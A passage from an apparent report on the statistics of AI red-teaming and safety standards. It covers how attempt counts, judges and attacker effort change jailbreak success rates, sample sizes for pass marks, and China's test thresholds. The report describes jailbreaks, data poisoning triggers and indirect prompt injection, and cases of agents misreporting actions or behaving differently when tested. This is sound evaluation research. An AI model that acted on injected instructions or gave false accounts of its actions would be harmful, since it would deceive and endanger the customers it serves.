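The effect also depends on how the successes are spread over the requests. The table compares three invented assistants, each with a 1% success rate for single attempts, by the share of requests that succeed at least once.

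| Attempts at each request | Every request succeeds 1% of the time | One request in ten succeeds 10% of the time, the rest never | One request in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish between these assistants, although they need different remedies. With the first, anyone who keeps trying will eventually get any answer they want, and the bank has no short list of weak spots to repair. With the last, repeating a request doesn't help an attacker, and the bank can look for the few requests that always work. Until the bank repairs those weaknesses, anyone who knows one of the requests will succeed on the first attempt.

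Some testers use the opposite rule. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), a request counts as a success only if all k attempts succeed. The probability of this is p^k, so extra attempts lower the rate. This rule suits a researcher measuring how reliable an attack is, but a bank that wants to prevent even one leak needs the rule that counts a request as a success if any attempt succeeds.

### What repeated attempts do to real models

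Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of the 89% came from repetition. They put the same 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, and collected 49 responses to each request at each of Huang's 49 settings. They also tried higher temperatures, which make answers more random.

For the larger version, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20% at almost every temperature setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance where they had practically none before. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but over 49 responses even a small chance can produce a success. For the smaller version, the success rate for single responses also rose with temperature.

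The researchers then tested whether elaborate attacks do better than repeating the plain request. They sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller version 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 jailbreaks on the same model, where the best reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A customer of the bank also couldn't raise the assistant's temperature, as the researchers did. Still, a researcher who gives a new attack 50 attempts should give the plain request 50 attempts as well.

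Sampling more responses per request can raise the attack success rate even at an ordinary temperature. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. With one response each, none succeeded. With 100 responses each, half succeeded according to the strictest of three judging methods, and 42% according to a person's informal check. The rate was 100% under a judging method that only looked for refusal phrases, partly because it counted incoherent text as a success.

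Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On another small model, they tested one attack with up to 25 responses per request, which succeeded on 64% of requests, and another with a single response, which succeeded on 32%. When both were allowed up to five responses, the first attack's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The change also reduced the first attack's separate lines of search from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers did not repeat the complete experiment and do not claim statistical significance.

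Even when two attacks are given the same number of attempts, their ranking can depend on that number, so a comparison has to specify it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another at the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Feng and colleagues offer a way to predict the rate for many attempts from a smaller test. They assume that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters. One of these, α, determines how fast the rate grows. If a tester has measured the rate for n attempts, the estimate for a larger number N is:

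rate for N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate for n) × (n / N)^α

Suppose 40% of the bank's test requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If α is 0.4, the formula predicts that 76% will succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. If α is only 0.1 because many requests have almost no chance of success, it predicts 52%. When the researchers used results from 100 attempts to predict the rate for 1,000, they were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

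That would save the bank 90% of the attempts, but the fitted values apply only to the chosen requests, attack, system and judge. The curve also gives every request some chance of success, so it can't describe an assistant that is completely safe against some requests. And the method assumes that attempts are independent, but a human attacker learns from each refusal.

The bank should choose the number of attempts based on how many an attacker could make. If the assistant ends a session after five suspicious messages and attackers can't easily start another, five is reasonable. If anyone can open a thousand sessions with a script, the bank should care more about the success rate over a thousand attempts.

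### Attacks made for the system

An attack success rate depends on the attackers' effort, which is harder to measure than the number of attempts. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US and British government institutes then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it.

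The model had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. A buyer who saw only the 11% rate might have concluded that the developer had nearly solved the problem. The rate was accurate for the attacks in the test, but real attackers can also adapt to a new model.

In another part of the work, NIST tried to make the agent carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance at each attempt, the second figure would be almost 100%, so the agent must have resisted some attacks nearly every time. The tasks also differed greatly in severity, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A bank would learn more from separate rates for each task than from the average.

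### Whether the goals are harmful and equally difficult

Two teams could agree on the number of attempts and the attackers' effort and still get poor measurements because of the requests they use. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of AI companies. Without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% succeeded at the first attempt, depending on the model.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that a model could answer without breaking any policy, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with one would be a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests is little evidence of how dangerous a model is. The bank could make the same error by counting a general answer to "What information do you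 hold about customers?" as a leak.

Attack success rates for different risks are hard to compare when the requests may differ in difficulty. If the bank's assistant fails 20% of the toxicity tests and 5% of the disclosure tests, it may be more prone to toxicity, or the toxicity tests may be easier for attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving someone a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The two rates can be compared if both sets of requests come from real conversations with the system, because the rates then describe how often each failure occurs in use.

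Judge error can also make two systems with the same true attack success rate appear to differ. In one of the paper's examples, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

Using the same procedure for both systems would not solve all these problems, since contamination, for instance, could still make one system look better than it is. A fair comparison also does not always require identical procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic speech in Canada, where testers need different prompts in English and French but should use the same definition of toxic speech.

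### How instructions to the attackers change the rate

Red teamers usually begin with written instructions, which reports often leave out. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer and colleagues studied how much these instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some were one line long, while others were more than 500 words. Some gave participants half an hour and others two weeks. Some never explained what counted as harmful.

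The researchers then ran a simulation. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three types of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy, which includes misuse of intellectual property. For each type, they named the harm at three levels of detail, from the general category to one specific example, which gave 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model produced 100 attacks from each set and used them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced valid results, and a single judge model scored them all.

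| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail in naming the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages for each level of detail combine types of harm that followed different patterns. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. The rate rose again at the highest level of detail only for psychological harm, from 16.0% to 22.7%. Against the largest target model, 13.9% of attacks based on the general category of physical harm succeeded, but only about 5% did when the instructions were more specific. The researchers suggest that explicitly mentioning a severe harm triggers a model's safeguards.

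The researchers also suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition draws a boundary and may prompt refusals. The evidence for this is weaker than the large number of attacks suggests. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, and of the five sets, only two had examples and only two had definitions. Anything else those sets had in common could explain the difference. When the researchers repeated the study with a stronger attacking model, neither effect was statistically significant until they removed the adjustment for differences between the five sets. The evidence on detail is stronger because they deliberately varied the amount of detail.

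Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical difference between target models multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and one between types of harm multiplied them by 1.24. If the success rate started at 17%, the first would raise it to about 21% and the second to about 20%. But the five targets were open models, all about equally easy to attack. When the researchers added a much more resistant commercial model, the multiplier for target models rose to about 5.7. The choice of harm therefore probably matters nearly as much as the choice of model only when the models have similar defences.

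A language model carried out all the attacks, although the original instructions were written for people. Human red teamers might ignore poor instructions or ask for clarification. The study shows how instructions can affect automated red teaming, but it gives only a reason to suspect that they affect human red teaming in the same way.

Two attack success rates reported without their instructions can still be compared if they are far enough apart. A difference of about seven percentage points, such as the one between instructions with and without examples, could easily reverse the order of two assistants with rates of 15% and 20%, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 5% and 80%. Feffer and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in calling a rate without its instructions "uninterpretable".

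### What a standard would have to fix or disclose

Each of these choices can change a rate enough to mislead a buyer. For each choice, the table gives an example of the effect and a disclosure that Part 8 could require.

| Choice | Example of its effect | Possible disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion and judge | Nguyen and colleagues: 50% or 100%, depending on the judging method | The written criterion, the judge's version and its errors on each system |
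| Goals | Chouldechova and colleagues: 31% to 52% without a jailbreak, on requests that were often harmless | The requests or the method of selecting them, with separate results for each risk |
| Attempts | Nguyen and colleagues: 0% with one attempt, 50% with 100 | Attempts per goal, the rule for stopping, and whether the rate counts attempts or goals |
| Attackers' effort | NIST: 11% with an existing attack, 81% with one made for the model | The attackers' time, skills, tools and access, and whether they adapted their attacks |
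| Instructions | Feffer and colleagues: 14% without examples, 22% with them | The text, or a description of its main features |
| System settings | Chouldechova and colleagues: a higher temperature raised the rate for 49 attempts | The version, settings and filters |

These disclosures would not require Part 8 to set a minimum number of prompts, and they would fit the scope ISO has published, which includes methods for analysing and interpreting results.

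Some disclosures could help real attackers. Feffer and colleagues suggest that testers who can't publish their instructions should describe them along the thirteen dimensions instead. The bank could likewise publish how it chose its goals and show the full list only to an assessor.

Testers should also keep the verdict on every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often couldn't correct a published rate because the original researchers had not kept detailed enough records. If the bank records ten attempts at each goal, it can later calculate the rate for one, five or ten. If a tester stops at the first success, nobody can tell how reliably the attack works. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, which would let readers compare two systems at any number that both testers covered.

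Disclosure mainly helps readers recognise comparisons they shouldn't make. For a valid comparison, the testers also have to use the same success criterion, the same counting rule and the same goals, or at least goals drawn by the same method from the same population. They then have to decide what counts as equal attack conditions. Identical attacks are easy to repeat, but they favour a system whose developer has already prepared for them. Giving equally skilled attackers equal time produces a result closer to what a buyer wants to know, but this is difficult to arrange across two companies.

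Existing attempts at a shared protocol have settled only part of this. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reimplemented 30 published attacks and ran them on the same requests with the same judge and success criterion. Each attack kept its own default settings, so the effort behind each rate could still differ. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that most attacks have many variants, and that using the same requests and judge doesn't determine which variant a researcher reports. A single rate is therefore "not wrong, but it is incomplete" without the results for the other variants.

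Part 8's objectives alone are therefore unlikely to make rates from different testers comparable. A buyer choosing between two assistants would do better to have one team test both, with the same goals, the same judge and the same amount of time to attack each.

### Uses for rates that can't be compared

Red teaming can be useful without a success rate. One confirmed leak of a fictitious customer's balance proves that the assistant can leak balances, however many attempts it took and whatever instructions the testers had. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and their criticism applies only when someone turns the findings into a measurement.

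The bank can also compare its assistant with an earlier version. If the same attacks succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts before a repair and in 2 of 100 afterwards, with the same settings and judge, the repair probably worked against those attacks. The bank would need to try new attacks to find out whether the assistant had become safer in general.

An unequal comparison can sometimes show which assistant is safer, if it is clear which result the difference in testing would raise. Suppose two teams use the same goals, criterion and judge, and their attackers are equally capable. The first team makes one attempt at each goal and succeeds on 30% of them. The second team attacks a rival assistant, makes 100 attempts at each goal and succeeds at least once on 10%. Extra attempts can't lower the share of goals on which a team succeeds at least once, so the rival's rate for a single attempt is at most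 10%, and the first assistant did worse. If the first team had succeeded on 10% and the second on 30%, the bank could not tell which assistant was safer.

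## How many prompts, and what a pass mark proves

Suppose the bank's testers ask the assistant for other people's account data in 1,000 separate conversations, and it never reveals any. The measured failure rate is 0%, but an assistant that leaks data in one in 2,000 conversations would pass the same test about 60% of the time. A test with no failures can therefore show only that the true failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends mainly on the number of prompts.

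### The rule of three

If every conversation has the same probability p of failing, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

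p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 prompts the bound is 0.3%. If the assistant has a million similar conversations a day, a test with no failures can't rule out 3,000 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower, or zero.

Each failure raises the bound. With one failure in 1,000 prompts it is about 0.47%, and with two it is 0.63%. The usual formula for a margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't work when there are no failures, because it gives a margin of zero, which would mean the bank had proved that the assistant never leaks.

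Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a system with a known failure rate would pass without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
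| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Less than 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first column is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second is the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined. Kaur concludes that such tests are adequate for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A few hundred prompts may be enough to show that the bank's assistant is rude less than 1% of the time. The bank would need about 300,000 prompts without a leak to show that the assistant leaks data less than once in 100,000 conversations.

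Comparing two versions takes more prompts than setting an upper bound for one. Kaur calculates that if an update cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the bank needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the prompts come from real use and that the judge is always right. The third assumption is the easiest to correct for when it fails. If the judge misses half of the failures, as one did in the government institutes' Japanese tests, the bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

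### Related prompts and repeated runs

To reach 1,000 prompts cheaply, the bank might write 40 requests and have a program reword each one until it has 25 versions. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so the 1,000 prompts contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. Statisticians describe this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m prompts in each group:

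effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is only 0.1, the bank's 1,000 prompts count as about 294 independent prompts, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 1%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate. A more exact calculation gives 0.6%, still twice the original bound. It assumes that each of the 40 requests has its own failure rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution. If all 25 versions of a request always succeed or fail together, the bank provides only 40 independent trials and the bound is 7%.

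Correlations in real benchmarks can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each maintenance rule, and ρ is about 0.9. Its full set of questions therefore gives only as much information as about 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, so the benchmark can't distinguish the three leading models, which score within a point of each other.

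*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) shows that confidence intervals can become unreliable when testers ignore such groups. The researchers drew sets of 100 questions from a mathematics benchmark that contains many variants of each problem. As they drew the questions from fewer original problems, the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 54%. The paper recommends estimating the correlation from earlier results, because a test with few groups contains little information about how much groups differ. *Position* (2025) compares several kinds of interval for clustered questions and finds that only a Bayesian model that represented the groups was accurate at all sample sizes.

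Repeated answers to the same prompt also form groups. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation (ρ) between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. More repetitions would have added little, because the effective number of answers per prompt approaches 1/ρ, or about 3.9, as repetitions increase. That limits these 120 prompts to the equivalent of 465 independent answers.

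The same limit applies when a judge rates the same item several times. Extrapolating from ten ratings per item, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that unlimited ratings of one item by the same model would provide as much information as one to about three independent ratings, depending on the model and the prompt. A simple precaution, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from earlier work by Miller, is to average the answers to each question and calculate the margin of error from those averages.

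Repetition is still useful for finding rare failures on a particular prompt, but importance sampling can measure them more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weighting each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one. If the altered model writes a certain answer one time in ten and the original one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition and could estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

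The method requires access to the model's internal weights, which a bank that buys its model from a developer may not have, and the tests covered only fairly small open models. The method also measures only one prompt at a time. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to attack the target model, the failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the failure probability was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how often the model fails when a customer words the same request differently.

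### What mixed models add to an average

Even with a good sample, the bank may want to use a score to measure how its assistant performs on the 100 mortgage questions in a benchmark, or to estimate how it would perform on other mortgage questions of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

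The two kinds of accuracy need different margins of error. In the benchmark example, assistants A and B both averaged 80% over five runs of 100 questions. A failed the same 20 questions every time, so its score on this benchmark is exact. Its margin for similar questions is about ±8 percentage points, because another set might contain more or fewer questions that it can't answer. B's failures were random, and its margin is about ±3.5 points for both kinds of accuracy.

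NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that testers often report an average without deciding whether they mean benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which extends to similar new questions. The usual margin of error, calculated from the spread of question scores, suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who wants the better model for new questions can't rely on such a lead.

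Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form:

ln(probability of a correct answer / probability of a wrong answer) = ability − difficulty

A system with an ability of 2 would correctly answer a question of difficulty 0 88% of the time and a question of difficulty 3 27% of the time. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each system but treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population.

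The researchers tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages but had narrower margins of error. This precision depends on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed, though testers can check some of them against the data.

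The mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the task about simple tables, the models behaved more like assistant A: they answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. They behaved more like assistant B on the task about whether arguments are logically valid, where the questions were more alike in difficulty but the models answered each one less consistently.

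Difficulty estimates can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong.

A mixed model would add little to the bank's clean disclosure test, because if no prompt produces a failure, the results can't show which prompts are harder. And generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, which may differ from what customers ask.

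### Why red-team prompts don't estimate failures in ordinary use

Red teamers choose prompts they expect to cause failures, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often customers will see a failure. Suppose the bank's red team succeeds in 40% of its attacks. In a million real conversations, perhaps 100 are attacks of that kind, and 0.2% of the rest contain a false statement. Attacks then cause 40 failures, while ordinary customers see about 2,000. The attacks would not have revealed those 2,000 failures, because no attacker asked the ordinary questions that caused them.

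Kaur makes the same point about tests that find no failures. If an assistant fails only on a kind of prompt that is common among customers but almost absent from the test, it can pass even though it fails for most of its users. Without reason to believe that test prompts resemble real ones, a test with no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use.

Kaur also compared two well-known sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the adversarial prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. This shows that they don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never meant them to. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

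To estimate how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, the bank could draw a random sample of past conversations, remove personal details and ask the assistant the customers' questions again. Before launch, it could use questions customers have sent to its staff. The bank should report this failure rate separately from the red team's results, since 40 leaked balances may do more damage than 2,000 answers that get opening hours slightly wrong.

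Red-team prompts also violate the assumption of independence. A tester who tries 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has completed one trial in Kaur's terms, because the independent unit is the whole campaign. To run a second trial, the bank needs a different tester who knows nothing of the first attempt. By the exact version of the rule of three, five independent campaigns without a leak are still consistent with a chance of up to 45% that the next campaign will find one.

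A clean campaign can still be good evidence if the bank knows how well its testers find weaknesses. Kaur recommends measuring this on a system known to be unsafe. The bank could build a leak into a copy of the assistant and see how often different testers find it. If they find the leak in 90% of campaigns against the leaky copy but report one in only 10% of campaigns against an acceptable assistant, the acceptable assistant is nine times as likely as the leaky copy to produce a clean campaign. If they reported a leak in 85% of campaigns against the acceptable assistant, it would be only 1.5 times as likely.

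### China's numerical requirements

The proposal for Part 8 sets no minimum number of prompts, but a Chinese national standard does. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video and can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

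Its predecessor, TC260-003 (February 2024), has the same question-bank sizes, sample sizes and pass rates, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The new text puts most of these figures in an appendix "for reference", but the 90% mark for acceptable content is in the main requirements.

The last column of the table gives the 95% interval for a result exactly at the pass mark with the smallest permitted sample.

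| What the test measures | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Interval at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable | 88–92% |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 92–97% |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 3–8% |

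For acceptable content, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points either side of 90%. A model whose true rate is 90% passes about half the time. One with a true rate of 89% passes about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 91% fails about 12% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, a tester would need a score of nearly 92%.

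These intervals treat the questions as an independent sample from a wider population, so they apply to what NIST calls generalized accuracy. If the tester only wants benchmark accuracy, which here means accuracy on the whole question bank, the margin falls to about ±1.3 points for a bank of the minimum 2,000 questions, ignoring random variation in the model's answers.

Acceptable content is free of 31 listed risks, from inciting people to subvert state power to discrimination and invasion of privacy. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the others, including privacy. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only 20 about privacy, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them. A model could fail all ten and lose only one percentage point overall. If it passed all ten, the upper bound on its failure rate for privacy would still be 26%.

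The questions are meant to provoke harmful output and don't represent ordinary use, so a 90% mark doesn't mean that users will see a harmful answer one time in ten. The mark also applies to the model's output before any further processing, and a service may have filters that stop some of the failures.

### Whether a standard should set numbers

With fixed numbers, a company knows when it has tested enough, small and large companies face the same minimum, and an inspector can check compliance by counting. If a standard asked only for "sufficient" prompts, a company could try 20, find no failures and declare its product safe, although the failure rate could be as high as 14%. TC260-003 required a verdict of conforming, not conforming or not applicable for each provision, and three responsible people had to sign a company's own assessment. Their signatures mean more when the requirements are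 precise, because a false claim about a sample of 1,000 is easier to expose than a false claim about adequate testing.

China's experience only partly supports this. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the regulator asked companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions. That is at least ten times the written minimum, so a company that prepared only the minimum would have fallen far short. In the introduction to its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET also considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and rapid model releases.

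One objection to numerical thresholds is that they are arbitrary. The clause that sets the 90% mark gives no reason for it, and nothing important changes between 89.9% and 90%. Speed limits have the same weakness and are still useful, but a standard can justify its thresholds better by basing them on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's method, a regulator decides how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay an acceptable one. If releasing the unsafe system is 100 times worse, the regulator should approve a system only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100.

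Suppose the regulator starts with even odds and wants to distinguish an unsafe system from one that fails half as often. If the unsafe system fails 1% of the time, 915 prompts without a failure would be enough. For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, it would take 9,204 and 92,097 prompts. The cost ratio and the starting odds are still matters of judgment, but people can see and dispute them more easily than an unexplained 90%.

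Companies can also train a system to pass the test. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), relaying a later Wall Street Journal report, describes specialised agencies that help AI companies pass the Chinese tests, much as tutors prepare students for a university entrance exam. The standard suggests that companies use a bank of test questions to improve a model and then test it again. If they use the same questions for the final assessment, a high score is weak evidence of how the model will handle new questions. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* quotes an employee who said the tests involved months of trial and error. Repeated attempts can also help a company pass by luck. With new questions each time, a model with a true rate of 89% would be more likely than not to pass a 90% check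 within four tries.

The standard requires monthly updates to the question banks, which helps less if the company writes the new questions itself. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold the test questions and control access to them. Limiting retests, or requiring companies to report every attempt, would deal with lucky passes. Both remedies work with fixed numbers. Leaving the numbers out wouldn't prevent either problem, since a company can train for any test whose questions it knows.

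The most serious objection to a single pass mark is that it treats an offensive joke and a leaked medical record as equal failures. What counts as a failure also varies between countries. The Decoder reports that a laboratory at Fudan University gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4% and OpenAI's older GPT-4o 7.1%. A rate that low probably reflects the laboratory's criteria more than the danger GPT-4o posed to its users.

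Separate thresholds for each risk would solve part of this problem, but the right threshold also depends on the application. This gives an international standard good reason to avoid a single pass mark, but less reason to leave the sample size entirely to the tester.

Part 8 could instead require testers to state in advance the highest failure rate they will accept for each risk, and to use enough prompts to show that the system stays within it. If the bank decided to accept at most one leak in 1,000 conversations, it would need about 3,000 independent prompts without a leak. A limit of 1% for rude answers would require about 300 prompts, or more if some answers failed. The standard would specify the calculation, the bank would choose the acceptable rate, and a buyer who could see that rate could judge whether it was strict enough.

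## What a passed assessment leaves untested

Suppose the bank's assistant has answered 3,000 disclosure prompts without a leak. Another 3,000 without a leak would lower the upper bound on its leak rate, but they would not show what happens if the assistant gains the power to move money, an attacker thinks of a new approach, or the developer replaces the model. Nor would they show whether the assistant behaves better in tests than with customers. Each of these questions needs a different kind of evidence.

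### Attacks and actions outside Part 8's scope

The proposal for Part 8 limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts. ISO/IEC name two techniques that this leaves out, data poisoning and model inversion. In data poisoning, someone plants material in the data a model learns from so that the model later misbehaves, perhaps only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase could send a million prompts without using it. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to recover information about its training data. This would matter if the bank had trained its model further on old letters from customers. The bank's disclosure test would probably miss such a leak, because the fictitious customers in that test were never in the training data.

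The proposers justify the limit by saying that governments and industry do most of their red teaming with prompts. That practice doesn't show that the other attacks are less harmful. The limit is still defensible, because checking training data takes different skills and much more access than questioning a chatbot. A bank that buys its model usually can't inspect the training data and has to rely on the developer.

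Part 8 also covers only systems that take in text and return text, while many current systems use tools and act. The bank might, for example, let its assistant freeze cards and make payments. A tester who scored only the assistant's replies could then miss several failures:

- The assistant tells a customer that it has frozen a stolen card, but the command failed.
- It pays the right amount to the wrong person and politely confirms the payment.
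- The payment system responds slowly, so the assistant sends the same payment twice.
- It reads a document that contains an outsider's instructions and acts on them as if they came from the customer.

The command a model writes to use a tool doesn't show whether the money arrived, though one could argue that Part 8 covers these cases because the command is text. The fourth case is also unclear because the proposal doesn't specify whether an attack counts as prompt-based if the text reaches the model through a document.

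Testers of such an assistant need to check its actions separately from its words. In most scenarios in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a program checked whether the agent had carried out a harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer concealed that action. The bank could similarly compare each reply with the entries in the customer's account.

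Part 7 may fill much of the gap. It applies to all AI systems, and its published scope, as ISS lists it, doesn't restrict attacks to prompts. A red team that followed it could examine the assistant's tools and the data behind the model. The OWASP manual already offers such guidance for agents and covers systems that handle images and other media.

However, Part 7 contains only guidance, and because it applies to every type of AI, it may include little about agents in particular. It also covers only red teaming. The duplicate payment can happen without an attacker, so conventional software testing is more likely to find it.

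The bank could combine several kinds of test, but Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two sound studies may fail to support a conclusion about the whole because they examined different things. Suppose one test shows that the assistant understands payment requests, and another shows that the payment system carries out valid commands. Neither shows that the assistant turns a request into the right command. Reynolds mentions legal-research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because of their design. A later study found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. The bank therefore needs at least some tests that run all the way from a customer's request to the resulting account entry.

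### Opponents who change their approach

A fixed test measures how well the assistant withstands the attacks on a list. Real attackers can try others, and they need only one that works. If the bank repairs every fault the test reveals, the assistant may eventually pass every item, while attackers switch to methods that aren't on the list. Adding more prompts of the same kind would then give a more precise estimate of how well the assistant withstands attacks that nobody uses any more.

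In a public competition with 464 participants, Dziemian and colleagues found that people who could revise their attacks successfully attacked each of 13 leading models at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, but the participants knew more about their targets than real attackers usually would. CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the results, concludes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security evaluations have to keep changing because attackers keep changing their methods.

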